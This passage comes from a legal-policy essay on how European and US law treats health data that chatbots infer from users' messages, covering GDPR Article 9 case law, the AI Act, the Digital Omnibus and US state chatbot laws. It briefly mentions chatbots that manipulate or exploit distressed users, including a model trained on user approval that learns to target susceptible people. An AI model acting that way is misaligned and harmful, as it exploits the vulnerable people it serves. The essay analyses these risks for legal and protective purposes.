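Health data need more than that. The GDPR defines them as data related to physical or mental health that reveal something about a person's health status. Article 9 prohibits processing them, along with data on traits such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Together these are called special category data. Article 9 also lists ten exceptions, of which a chatbot provider might try five:

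- The person has given explicit consent for a specified purpose.
- The processing protects someone's vital interests, and the person the data are about is physically or legally unable to consent.
- The person has manifestly made the data public.
- The processing is necessary for health care, under a professional bound by secrecy.
- The processing serves a substantial public interest and has a basis in EU or national law.

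The list does not include contracts or legitimate interests. A provider that relies on either one to process conversations about recipes and spreadsheets must therefore also meet one of the listed conditions when a user mentions an antidepressant.

Purpose limitation bars a company from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for, unless the person consents or a law allows it. To judge compatibility, the company must consider the link between the purposes, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the person, and any safeguards. Almost all of these factors would count against a provider that used a note about Ruth's despair to sell her a sleep aid.

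Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may use health data for such a decision only with explicit consent or on the public interest ground, and it must add safeguards. Giving someone a gentler reply probably isn't significant enough to count, but refusing them insurance would be. Article 22 normally doesn't apply if a person reviews the decision, unless the review is a formality. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A self-harm score that reviewers almost always accepted might count as a decision for the same reason.

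### The Court's three judgments on deduction

The GDPR does not specify whether Article 9 covers traits that can only be inferred. The Court of Justice has answered that question in three judgments.

The 2022 case OT (C-184/20) began when the head of a Lithuanian organisation that received public money failed to file a declaration of private interests. An ethics commission would have published the declaration online, including his partner's name, from which readers could deduce his sexual orientation. Wiggin's *Court of Justice of European Union finds personal data that indirectly reveals* explains that Article 9 covers data "revealing" traits such as ethnic origin or political opinions, which easily includes deductions, but data "concerning" sex life or sexual orientation, which suggests a more direct link. The Court decided that reading the two words differently would protect some sensitive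 traits less than others without good reason, and held that Article 9 covers indirect disclosure too. Article 9 also uses "concerning" for health data, so the reasoning matters for Ruth.

Meta (C-252/21, 2023) arose after Germany's competition authority ordered the company to stop combining Facebook accounts with data from other websites and apps unless users consented. Some of those sites dealt with subjects such as health or religion. The Court held that Article 9 applies if the data allow someone to learn a sensitive trait, regardless of whether Meta wanted to learn it or whether the conclusion is correct. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9's ban. The Court also held that visiting a website does not count as manifestly making the visit public.

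Lindenapotheke (C-21/23), decided in October 2024, is the case closest to a conversation about medication. A German pharmacy sold medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued it for processing customers' order data without their consent. The Court treated the names, addresses and product details as health data because they could link a person to a medicine and what it treats. It did so even though the medicines did not need a prescription and customers might have been buying them for someone else. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had recommended the opposite, arguing that such orders support only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions.

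The law firm Baker McKenzie concludes from these cases that the company's intent, the accuracy of a deduction and even the probability of anyone making it are irrelevant. The point about probability may go too far. In Lindenapotheke, the Court relied on some probability that the customers were buying for themselves, so a remote possibility might not be enough. But the Court set no threshold, so it is unclear how strong the other clues to Ruth's crash would have to be before her remark about a junction became health data.

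### The British test

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes a narrower view. Under its guidance, whether an inference counts as special category data depends on how certain it is and, above all, on whether the organisation means to draw it. A company that sets out to infer someone's health, or to treat them differently because of a guess about it, is processing special category data even if the guess is weak. If the data merely make a guess possible and the company doesn't act on it, Article 9 of the UK GDPR does not apply.

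Under this guidance, a surname that suggests an ethnic background is ordinary data unless, for example, a company uses surnames to advertise to one ethnic group. In OT, a partner's name counted as sensitive data even without any such plan. British courts may consider the three EU judgments but do not have to follow them, because all three came after the UK's obligation to follow new rulings ended in 2020.

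The ICO's test suits chatbots better in one respect, because it focuses on what the provider does with an inference. Its weakness is that outsiders cannot easily see intent. An advertising system may learn to show certain ads to people who sleep badly without anyone having told it to look for insomnia. The ICO's guidance could still apply if the system treats those people differently because of what it has inferred, but perhaps nobody knows that it does.

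### Does everything become sensitive data?

Critics of the Court's approach argue that almost any data can reveal a sensitive trait to someone skilled enough at analysing it. A shopping list can suggest a pregnancy, and a language model might find signs of depression in requests for recipes. If the test is what data could reveal, the law's strictest category grows whenever models improve, so a company that complies now could later break the law without changing its data or practices.

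Moerel and Storm make a related argument about training data in *Using special categories of data for training LLMs*. Developers train models on public web pages that mention politicians' beliefs and celebrities' illnesses, and could not get consent from everyone mentioned. Moerel and Storm therefore think a strict reading of Article 9 would effectively ban language models. They point to GC and Others v CNIL, in which the Court applied Article 9 to search engines only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine does not have to check every page in advance, but it must check a result when the person concerned objects. Moerel and Storm would treat model developers in much the same way.

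That argument is weaker when the data come from the chatbot's own users. A search engine links to what others have published, whereas a chatbot provider collects Ruth's messages itself and decides whether to save notes, run classifiers or sell ads. The provider can also ask her for consent, which it could not do with the millions of people whose data appear on web pages.

Supporters of a broad rule fear that a narrow one would be easy to evade. If only stated conditions counted, a company could avoid the word "depression" and do the same harm by targeting people who are awake at 4 a.m. and buy certain tablets. Wrong guesses can also do harm, which is a good reason for the rule to cover them. For example, an employer might believe a mistaken flag for depression.

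I think the broad rule is right for inferences that a company stores or acts on. It works less well for inferences that are only possible, because a company that ignores them faces much the same legal problem as one that exploits them.

### Answering Ruth's question

Suppose Ruth lives in Dublin. When the chatbot reads Saturday's question about ibuprofen and sertraline, the provider is very likely processing health data. Lindenapotheke involved the names of medicines linked to identifiable customers, and Ruth's message links the names of two medicines to her account. It makes little difference that she might be asking for her mother. Monday's remark about the junction would probably be ordinary data on its own. But if the service combines all three messages into one text for the model, the Meta judgment suggests Article 9 could cover all of it.

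Most of the exceptions do not apply. A private chat is not public, and no doctor or pharmacist bound by secrecy is responsible for the reply. That leaves explicit consent. Ruth chose to ask, but she did not expressly agree to the processing of her health data by typing a question. The provider would be safer if it asked her once, in plain words, whether it may use the health information she shares when answering her.

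Consent works reasonably well for this purpose. It must be free, and companies often undermine that by demanding data a service doesn't need, but no service can answer a question about sertraline without processing the word. But consent must also be informed, and Ruth knows what she has disclosed, not what a model could infer from it. And if her question is about her mother, and the conversation makes clear who her mother is, Ruth can't consent on her mother's behalf.

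### A passing inference in the activations

While the model writes its reply, its activations may encode that Ruth is depressed, even if the reply never mentions it. Article 9 can cover this only if activations are personal data.

The nearest official guidance is Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. It concerns the parameters of a trained model and the people in its training data. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting those people's data directly and the chance of obtaining it through queries are both insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model is anonymous just because its parameters are numbers. The opinion does not analyse special category data or settle the status of activations.

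Others are more sceptical. Moerel and Storm note that the Hamburg and Danish data protection authorities consider that language models do not contain personal data. The Hamburg authority reasons that training breaks text into fragments and turns them into general statistical patterns, which no longer concern particular people. One could add that activations may vanish within seconds and that nobody normally looks at them. If Ruth used her right to a copy of her data, she would learn nothing from a file of millions of unlabelled numbers.

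But Hamburg's reasoning does not apply well to activations. They come from Ruth's own messages while she is using her account, so the provider knows whose they are. Researchers can read some attributes from them with probes, and providers can keep some intermediate states for hours to save computation. The EDPB's standard depends on what someone could reasonably extract, so under it activations are probably personal data for as long as they exist.

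This may matter little in practice while nobody reads the activations. They are a by-product of answering, so consent to use health data for the reply should cover them too. But if the provider attaches a probe to detect depression, it is drawing the inference deliberately and for its own purpose, and would need an exception under both the EU's rule and the ICO's.

### Writing a safety note

A note that Ruth may be at risk of suicide is health data under any of these tests, even if the note is wrong. If OpenAI wrote one of its safety summaries about her, that would be such a note.

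"Vital interests" sounds like the obvious exception, since the note might save her life. But Article 9 allows it only if the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent. The standard case is an unconscious patient in an ambulance. Ruth is awake and typing, and the chatbot could ask her. The same limit applies when she threatens somebody else, because what matters is whether the person described in the data can consent. (Article 6 has a vital interests basis without this condition, which may be why the exception looks wider than it is. Health data have to satisfy both articles.)

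A provider could reply that someone in an acute crisis cannot make a free decision, which may be true of a person in a psychotic episode. But suicidal thoughts do not in themselves remove legal capacity, and a chatbot is poorly placed to judge who has lost it. The argument is also weaker for a note the provider keeps in case of a future crisis than for an emergency call. It is somewhat stronger for a 13-year-old, who may be too young to consent alone, although a parent might be able to consent in advance.

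Explicit consent at sign-up would be a clearer legal basis. Users could agree, while calm, that the service may record signs of serious risk. But they would have to be free to refuse or to withdraw consent later, and some of those who refused would be among the people who most need help. OpenAI's safety summaries have no clear opt-out, so the company would have difficulty relying on consent to write them about European users.

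The exception for substantial public interest would avoid this problem, but it applies only where a law authorises the processing. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process sensitive data to protect children and at-risk adults from harm, including when asking for consent would defeat the purpose. The EU has no general equivalent for chatbots, so a provider would depend on each member state's law. Legislators could pass a similar rule limited to crisis detection, without permitting any commercial use.

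### Choosing an advertisement

If the provider uses Saturday's question to pick an advertisement, Article 9 applies again, and explicit consent is the only realistic exception. Ruth would have to agree to this specific use, since her consent to an answer about ibuprofen would not cover it. The provider could not require her to accept advertising based on her health before answering. Probably few people would agree if the request were worded honestly.

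OpenAI's policy in Europe is to choose ads from the current conversation, without using past chats or memory. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a single question can contain health data. OpenAI also bans ads in sensitive conversations. That ban matters legally as well as ethically, because a system that fails to recognise such a conversation might process health data without a legal exception that allows it.

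The provider also could not avoid Article 9 by taking the same information from a safety note. Doing so would breach purpose limitation as well. That use of the note would be hard to prove, though, because Ruth would see only the ad.

### Manipulation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses what a system does to people, and two of its bans could apply to the insurer's chatbot that plays on Ruth's fear. The bans took effect in February 2025, and fines for breaking them can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

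One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The other covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system's objective or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour, and it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Including effects is useful because a model trained on user approval can learn to target susceptible people without anyone intending it, as Williams and colleagues showed in simulation.

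But the thresholds are high. Ruth's fear might count as a disability if she has long-lasting post-traumatic stress, but the act does not list being tired and alone at 4 a.m. as a vulnerability. Its example of an economic vulnerability is extreme poverty, so the airline customer in Jiang and colleagues' tests, who was only short of money, might not qualify. That customer stood to lose $270, and an overpriced insurance policy might cost Ruth a few hundred euros. A regulator could doubt that either loss is significant harm. A companion chatbot that encouraged a dependent user to harm himself would be a much clearer case.

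The act's rules on emotion recognition cover only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour such as their face, voice or gait. Under the European Commission's guidelines, inferring emotions from the way someone types counts as emotion recognition, but inferring them from the content of a text does not. The rules therefore apply to a chatbot that infers despair from Ruth's trembling voice, but not to one that infers it from her words. They would probably also cover Wei and colleagues' chatbot, which used people's heart rate and pupil size.

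Even for voice, the ban applies only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Elsewhere, the main duty is to tell people the system is in use, with further requirements for high-risk systems due later. For text, the GDPR is still the main protection.

### The advertising ban and its gap

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, has a stricter rule on advertising than the GDPR. Article 26(3) bars online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses special category data. Baker McKenzie notes that the ban has no exemptions, so even explicit consent cannot lift it.

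But the act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public at their request. Facebook plainly qualifies, but an ordinary chatbot probably does not, because a private conversation like Ruth's is not spread to the public. The ban would cover Meta if it used conversations with its assistant to choose sensitive ads on Facebook or Instagram in the EU, but probably not a company that showed the same ad inside the chat. A companion service on which users publish characters for others might fall somewhere in between.

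Classifying ChatGPT's search function as a very large online search engine would not clearly solve this. Providers of such search engines must assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to fundamental rights, but Article 26(3) refers only to platforms. It is also unclear what counts as profiling. An ad matched only to the word "mattress" in the current message may not involve evaluating Ruth, but an ad based on an inference that she has insomnia does. Conversations where targeted ads could draw on the most intimate material may therefore have weaker protection than a social media feed.

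### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is revising the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. An earlier draft, leaked in November 2025, would have limited Article 9 to data that "directly reveal" a trait. Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* explains that traits deduced through profiling would no longer automatically have counted as sensitive. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) gave the example of a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones, notices regular visits to a clinic, and infers an illness. Under the draft, the employer could have kept that inference on file for decisions about promotion.

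The Commission dropped this change before it published its proposal on 19 November 2025. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, quotes the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, as saying she was "quite relieved". The proposal instead added an exception for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), companies would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any they found, unless removal took disproportionate effort.

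The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The table compares the two texts. Its description of the Council's position comes from *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026).

| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
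| Traits that can only be inferred | Leaked plan to narrow Article 9 dropped | No narrowing |
| Sensitive data left over in AI training data | Allowed under conditions; remove if found, or shield from use if removal is too hard | Allowed only if incidental; delete if found, or keep out of outputs and away from third parties if deletion is impossible |
| Legal basis for AI | Legitimate interests named explicitly | The same, with safeguards and the right to object restated |
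| Definition of personal data | Data are not personal for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person | Definition unchanged, but a similar rule for recipients of pseudonymised data |

The last row could matter when a provider passes profiles to someone else. If the provider replaced the names on a list of distressed users with codes before sharing it, the GDPR might not apply to a recipient who could not identify those users. The provider would still need an exception to share the list.

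The Council of the European Union's May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), is more explicit about chatbots. Under the draft, the AI exception does not cover sensitive data collected through prompts while a system is in use, or cases where the purpose requires sensitive data. If the final law keeps that approach, the exception will help a developer whose training data happen to contain somebody's diagnosis, but not a provider that uses Ruth's messages to detect crises or choose ads. Those two uses would still depend on the existing exceptions.

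Campaigners worry more about old conversations. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy activist Max Schrems calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation of Europeans", and noyb warns that companies could feed decades of chats and posts to AI without asking. The new legal basis does make it easier to use ordinary personal data, but companies must still weigh their interests against users', as Cornelißen points out. It also satisfies only Article 6, so a company that wanted to train on Ruth's question about sertraline would have to satisfy Article 9 as well. On the other side, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports both the new legal basis and the exception for incidental sensitive data.

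The proposal would also loosen purpose limitation by treating the reuse of data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose. Under the Council's May draft, research may serve commercial interests, but a company's own description of its work as research is not enough. That condition would matter if, for example, a provider wanted to study how distressed users respond to different sales messages.

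None of this is law yet. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments and that Parliament has no position. Rudl expects one in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can start only once Parliament has a position, so the leaked idea of protecting only direct disclosures could in principle return.

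### Enforcement so far

Among European data protection authorities, Italy's has acted most often against chatbots, though not over inferred health data. In February 2023 it ordered the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data. It warned that an app that influences people's moods could endanger children and emotionally fragile adults. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million for lacking a proper legal basis for processing data, giving users inadequate information and failing to check their ages.

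The same authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly because the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it, and a court in Rome reportedly annulled it in March 2026.

In 2023, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, issued a preliminary notice against Snap because it suspected that the company had not properly assessed the privacy risks of My AI, a chatbot popular with teenagers. The ICO closed the case the following year without a penalty after Snap revised its assessment.

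These authorities mostly examined what the companies had published or documented, such as privacy notices, age checks and risk assessments. To find out whether a provider infers that a user is depressed and uses that inference to choose ads, they would have to inspect its classifiers and advertising system. They have the power to demand that access. Ireland's Data Protection Commission would be mainly responsible for inspecting ChatGPT, because OpenAI has its EU base in Dublin.

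## What does United States law require and forbid?

United States law protects health information mainly according to who holds it, and the federal health privacy law usually does not cover a general chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and Washington State restricts the use of health data, including inferred data, without consent. Other state laws require companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. A provider can probably satisfy both the privacy laws and the chatbot laws when it shows a user a helpline number. Keeping a lasting note or alerting a friend is legally riskier.

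### Why HIPAA rarely applies

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health insurers, most healthcare providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and companies that handle patient data for them. If Ruth's doctor enters a note about sertraline into a chatbot that a company runs under contract for the clinic, HIPAA protects the note. HIPAA normally doesn't protect the same words when Ruth types them into her own ChatGPT account, or a copy of a medical record that she downloads from the clinic and uploads to a chatbot herself.

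Some users wrongly assume that HIPAA protects what they tell general chatbots. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 American adults who used these chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Seven believed that HIPAA or similar rules protected their conversations. One of them had signed confidentiality papers with therapists and assumed she had accepted something similar when she clicked "agree" for ChatGPT. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used what they wrote, and 13 never read privacy policies. A sample of 21 online volunteers cannot show how common these beliefs are among all users.

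Ten participants withheld or disguised details. One asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a 65-year-old woman in a book. Nine wanted chatbots to recognise conversations about mental health and offer more privacy protection, such as a reminder or the option to delete the chat afterwards. To do that, a chatbot would first have to infer that the conversation was sensitive.

### What the FTC can do

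The FTC enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" that applies to most companies, inside or outside healthcare. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

The FTC used these powers against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that had promised to keep clients' health information private. According to the FTC, BetterHelp gave users' email addresses, IP addresses and answers to health questions to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. In 2023 BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million towards refunds and to stop sharing health data for advertising. Even an email address reveals health information when it comes from a counselling service's customer list, because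 it shows that its owner sought counselling. The same reasoning could apply to a clinic that uploaded its patients' email addresses to target them with ads in ChatGPT.

Cerebral, which provides mental health treatment online, settled similar charges in 2024. The FTC alleged that tracking code on its website and apps had passed data about nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. Cerebral had also sent more than 6,000 patients promotional postcards, without envelopes, that appeared to reveal their diagnosis and treatment. It agreed to pay about $5.1 million in refunds and a $10 million penalty, which the order reduced to $2 million because the company could not afford more. The order also bans Cerebral from using health information for most advertising.

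Both companies sold mental health care, and both cases relied largely on broken promises. The same argument could apply to a general chatbot. OpenAI tells users that its safety summaries are not meant for personalisation, so if it used them to choose ads, the FTC could argue that it had deceived users. A company that had made no such promise would be harder to challenge, because the FTC would probably have to prove that the practice was unfair.

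The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule requires some companies outside HIPAA to tell users and the FTC about a breach of their health information. Under a 2024 revision, a breach expressly includes unauthorised disclosure by the company itself as well as a hack. The FTC has explained that health information can include facts inferred from purchases or location. The prescription discount service GoodRx paid $1.5 million in 2023 in the first case under the rule.

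However, the rule mainly covers personal health records, which are electronic records that can draw health information from several sources and are managed mainly for the individual. A chatbot that imports hospital records and fitness data might qualify, but one that holds only Ruth's messages probably would not.

### Inferences in Washington and California

The Washington State Legislature wrote the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) to cover companies that HIPAA leaves out. The act protects information that identifies a person's "past, present, or future physical or mental health status", including their use of prescribed medication. It also covers health information that a company derives from other data, such as "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data". The act counts inferring as collecting, so a company cannot avoid it by inferring a diagnosis instead of asking for one.

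If Ruth lived in Seattle, her question about sertraline would count as health data immediately. Her remark about the junction would count only once the provider used it to link her to a health condition. The Washington State Board of Nursing's *My Health My Data FAQ* (2025) gives the example of a retailer that assigned shoppers a "pregnancy prediction score" from their purchases. Like British guidance on the GDPR, this part of the act focuses on what a company does with ordinary data, not on everything the data might reveal.

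A company may collect health data only with consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something the person has requested. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The company can answer Ruth's question without her consent because she requested the answer, but it would almost certainly need consent to choose an ad based on the question. To share the data, it needs a separate consent unless sharing is necessary for the requested service. To sell the data, it needs a signed authorisation, which expires after a year. The authorisation requirement would not necessarily stop a transfer like the Character.AI sale, because the act does not treat a transfer in bankruptcy as a sale if the buyer takes over the business's assets and complies with the act.

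California's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, is less strict but covers inferences just as clearly. Its definition of personal information includes "inferences drawn" from other data "to create a profile about a consumer", and lists "psychological trends" among the things a profile might reflect. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that companies must disclose these inferences to people who ask for their data, even if the companies generated the inferences themselves. If Ruth lived in California, she could therefore ask whether a provider had labelled her an insomniac. Since 2025 the definition has also explicitly covered personal information in AI systems that can output it.

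Californians can also tell a company to limit its use of sensitive information, including health data. This right applies only if the company collects or processes the information to infer characteristics about the person. The company generally does not need consent before using the information, so an adult who never changes her settings gets much less protection than she would in Washington.

### Laws that require chatbots to respond to suicide risk

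New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, 2025, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires any company that offers a companion to have a protocol that includes "detection of user expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm" and a referral to crisis services. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation.

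It is unclear which general chatbots the law covers. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces the definition, which covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. Such a system must remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that remembered Ruth's insomnia and asked how she was feeling might meet this definition, but the law excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help.

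The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It requires companies to have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The referral requirement implies a duty to detect such statements. From July 2027, companies must report how many referrals they made and how they detect suicidal ideation, without including personal information. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

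Washington State's companion chatbot law, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires "reasonable methods for identifying expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders", but sets no limits on what else a company may do with the results. It also restricts emotional manipulation of minors. For example, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from feigning loneliness or guilt when a child tries to leave. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the law does not require proof that the manipulation was likely to cause significant harm.

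### Age checks and Adam's Law

California went further with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee traces the law to a proposed ballot initiative that Common Sense Media and OpenAI abandoned in favour of legislation. Most of the law's duties take effect in July 2027.

The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lets companies either determine users' ages or apply the protections for children to everyone. The second option would involve less profiling, but adults would face default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day unless the company knew they were adults. Most companies will therefore probably prefer to determine age.

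They must first use California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. Under that act, apps request a user's age bracket from the operating system or app store, which relies on the age entered at account setup. As passed in 2025, the act also requires developers to use their own information if it is clear and convincing evidence that the supplied age is wrong. A chatbot's inference could therefore override the age a user or parent entered, but a weak guess should not.

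Adam's Law treats some protective and commercial uses of the same information differently. By default, a chatbot may not use a child's earlier conversations in later ones, but the law exempts information necessary for the child's safety. A company could therefore keep a note about self-harm while ordinary memory was off. It may not sell the child's data or use personal information from the child's chats to target ads, but it may target ads based on an interest in a product that the child expresses during the session.

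If a company determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It need not notify a parent if doing so could put the child at risk of serious harm. Once it has given notice, it must keep any record of a conversation that indicates the risk for at least three years. That record could help investigators or the child's family, but it also means a sensitive profile stays in storage much longer than a temporary note would.

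### Utah's limits on therapy chatbots

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers generative chatbots that a company presents as therapy or that a reasonable person would believe can provide it. ChatGPT probably falls outside this definition in ordinary use.

The law bans these companies from selling users' identifiable health information or messages. They also may not use what someone writes to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, except when advertising the chatbot itself. This ban applies even if the user consents. It also applies if the company first turns a message into a score, because the company would still be using the message. Fines reach $2,500 per violation.

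The ban on sharing could also block a protective use. It has exceptions for health plans, for healthcare providers and for contractors that help the chatbot function, but none for friends or relatives. Read literally, it would prevent a therapy chatbot from telling a friend that a user had discussed suicide, even if the user had nominated that friend in advance.

### Which laws are in force

According to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), 11 states had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Oregon's law also takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). The table covers the main laws discussed here, as of early December 2026.

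| Law | Effective date | Duty to detect suicide risk | Limits on use of health data |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | In force | No | Access to inferences; right to limit some uses |
| Washington My Health My Data Act | In force since March 2024 | No | Consent or necessity |
| Utah mental health chatbot law | In force since May 2025 | No | No sale; no ads based on messages |
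| New York companion law | In force since November 2025 | Yes | None |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Implied | None, except in reports to the state |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Yes | None |
| California Adam's Law | Main duties from July 2027 | Implied, for children | No sale; strict limits on ads |

Congress could replace this patchwork but had not done so by the summer of 2026. The House passed a package of online child safety measures in late June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that its future was unclear because the Senate's versions differed. President Trump had warned states not to regulate AI, but six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that they were increasingly doing so.

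### Can a provider obey both kinds of law?

Suppose a company builds a detector to comply with New York's law and runs it on all its American users. If Ruth, in Seattle, writes that she wants to die, her message is health data under Washington law. Until January 2027, no Washington statute requires a companion chatbot to look for such messages, so the company would need her consent or would have to show that detection was necessary for the service she requested. It could argue that a reasonably safe conversation is part of that service, but it could have answered her question about ibuprofen without assessing her suicide risk.

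The company's argument becomes much stronger on 1 January, when HB 2225 begins to forbid companies to offer a companion chatbot without a detection protocol. The company then cannot lawfully provide the service Ruth requested without one. Courts generally try to interpret two laws from the same legislature so that people can obey both. But HB 2225 does not mention the My Health My Data Act, which has no general exception for processing that another law requires.

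The act has no exception for suicide risk either. It lets companies use health data to prevent or investigate harassment, fraud and illegal activity. A company could rely on this exception if a user planned to kill somebody else, but not if he planned to kill himself, because suicide is not a crime. Another exception covers public health activities as described in HIPAA's regulations, but it is a poor fit for a private company's detector because those activities mostly involve reporting to health authorities.

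The argument from necessity also covers only what HB 2225 requires companies to do: identify "expressions" of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. The law does not require them to infer despair from a sleepless night and an avoided junction, keep a note for later conversations, or contact a friend. Consent is a safer basis for these steps. OpenAI could ask for it when someone sets up Trusted Contact, but getting consent for safety summaries would be as difficult as in Europe. Washington users can also demand the deletion of their health data, and the act makes no exception for safety notes.

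The same conflict might affect people outside Washington. The act protects anyone whose health data a company collects in the state, and it defines collecting to include processing. Privacy + Security Academy's *The Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) argues that this could cover huge amounts of data about people elsewhere. If a data centre in Washington processed a New Yorker's chats, the company might have to follow both New York's detection rule and Washington's consent rule for the same message. The company could again argue that detection was necessary, because New York forbids it to offer the companion without detection. California's SB 243 does not resolve such conflicts, because it expressly leaves companies' other legal duties in place.

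### Enforcement on inferred health data

No published FTC order or court ruling appears to have decided how these laws apply to health information that a chatbot inferred. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how their companion chatbots work and how they use personal information from conversations. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

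In the closest case, the publisher of the health website Healthline agreed in 2025 to pay $1.55 million to settle claims by California's attorney general, partly because it had shared with advertisers the titles of articles people read. Some titles suggested that the reader had just received a particular diagnosis. A company whose chatbot sends chat titles to trackers could face a similar claim.

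Washington's act allows private lawsuits, but plaintiffs must sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which requires an injury to their business or property. Ruth might have a claim if an ad that exploited her insomnia led her to buy something useless, but distress at being profiled would not be enough.

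## Which safeguards limit misuse without losing the protection?

The safeguards that preserve the most protection let a provider make inferences but limit who can use them, for what and for how long. Hiding clues from the chatbot works only sometimes, and it can also remove information the chatbot needs to give a useful answer or detect danger. Erasing an attribute inside the model is unreliable. Limits on use are also hard for users to check, so they mostly have to take the provider's word for them.

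### Rewriting a message by hand

Users who leave clues about themselves out of their messages don't have to trust anyone, but most people are bad at spotting the clues. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults four short, invented online comments each. A language model could infer one of eight attributes, such as age, income or place of birth, from each comment.

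Participants first rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute from a comment. They recognised the right one 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. The researchers then told them which attribute the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites stopped the model from inferring the attribute. People who have to work out for themselves what to hide would presumably do worse.

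Many participants changed the wording but left the clue in place. For example, one comment mentioned that an MBA had opened doors. Deleting a word about careers left the qualification visible, while replacing "MBA" with "my degree" hid it.

| Strategy | Share of rewrites that used it | Share of those that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Leaving words out | 33% | 63% |
| Using a more general term | 19% | 67% |
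| Being vague | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

The success rates in the table are too high, because they come from 124 rewrites that the researchers picked so that about half would be effective. The ranking is more useful, although the last two rows cover only about a dozen rewrites each. None of the eight attributes concerned health. The texts were also comments, and removing a detail from a comment doesn't give anyone a worse answer.

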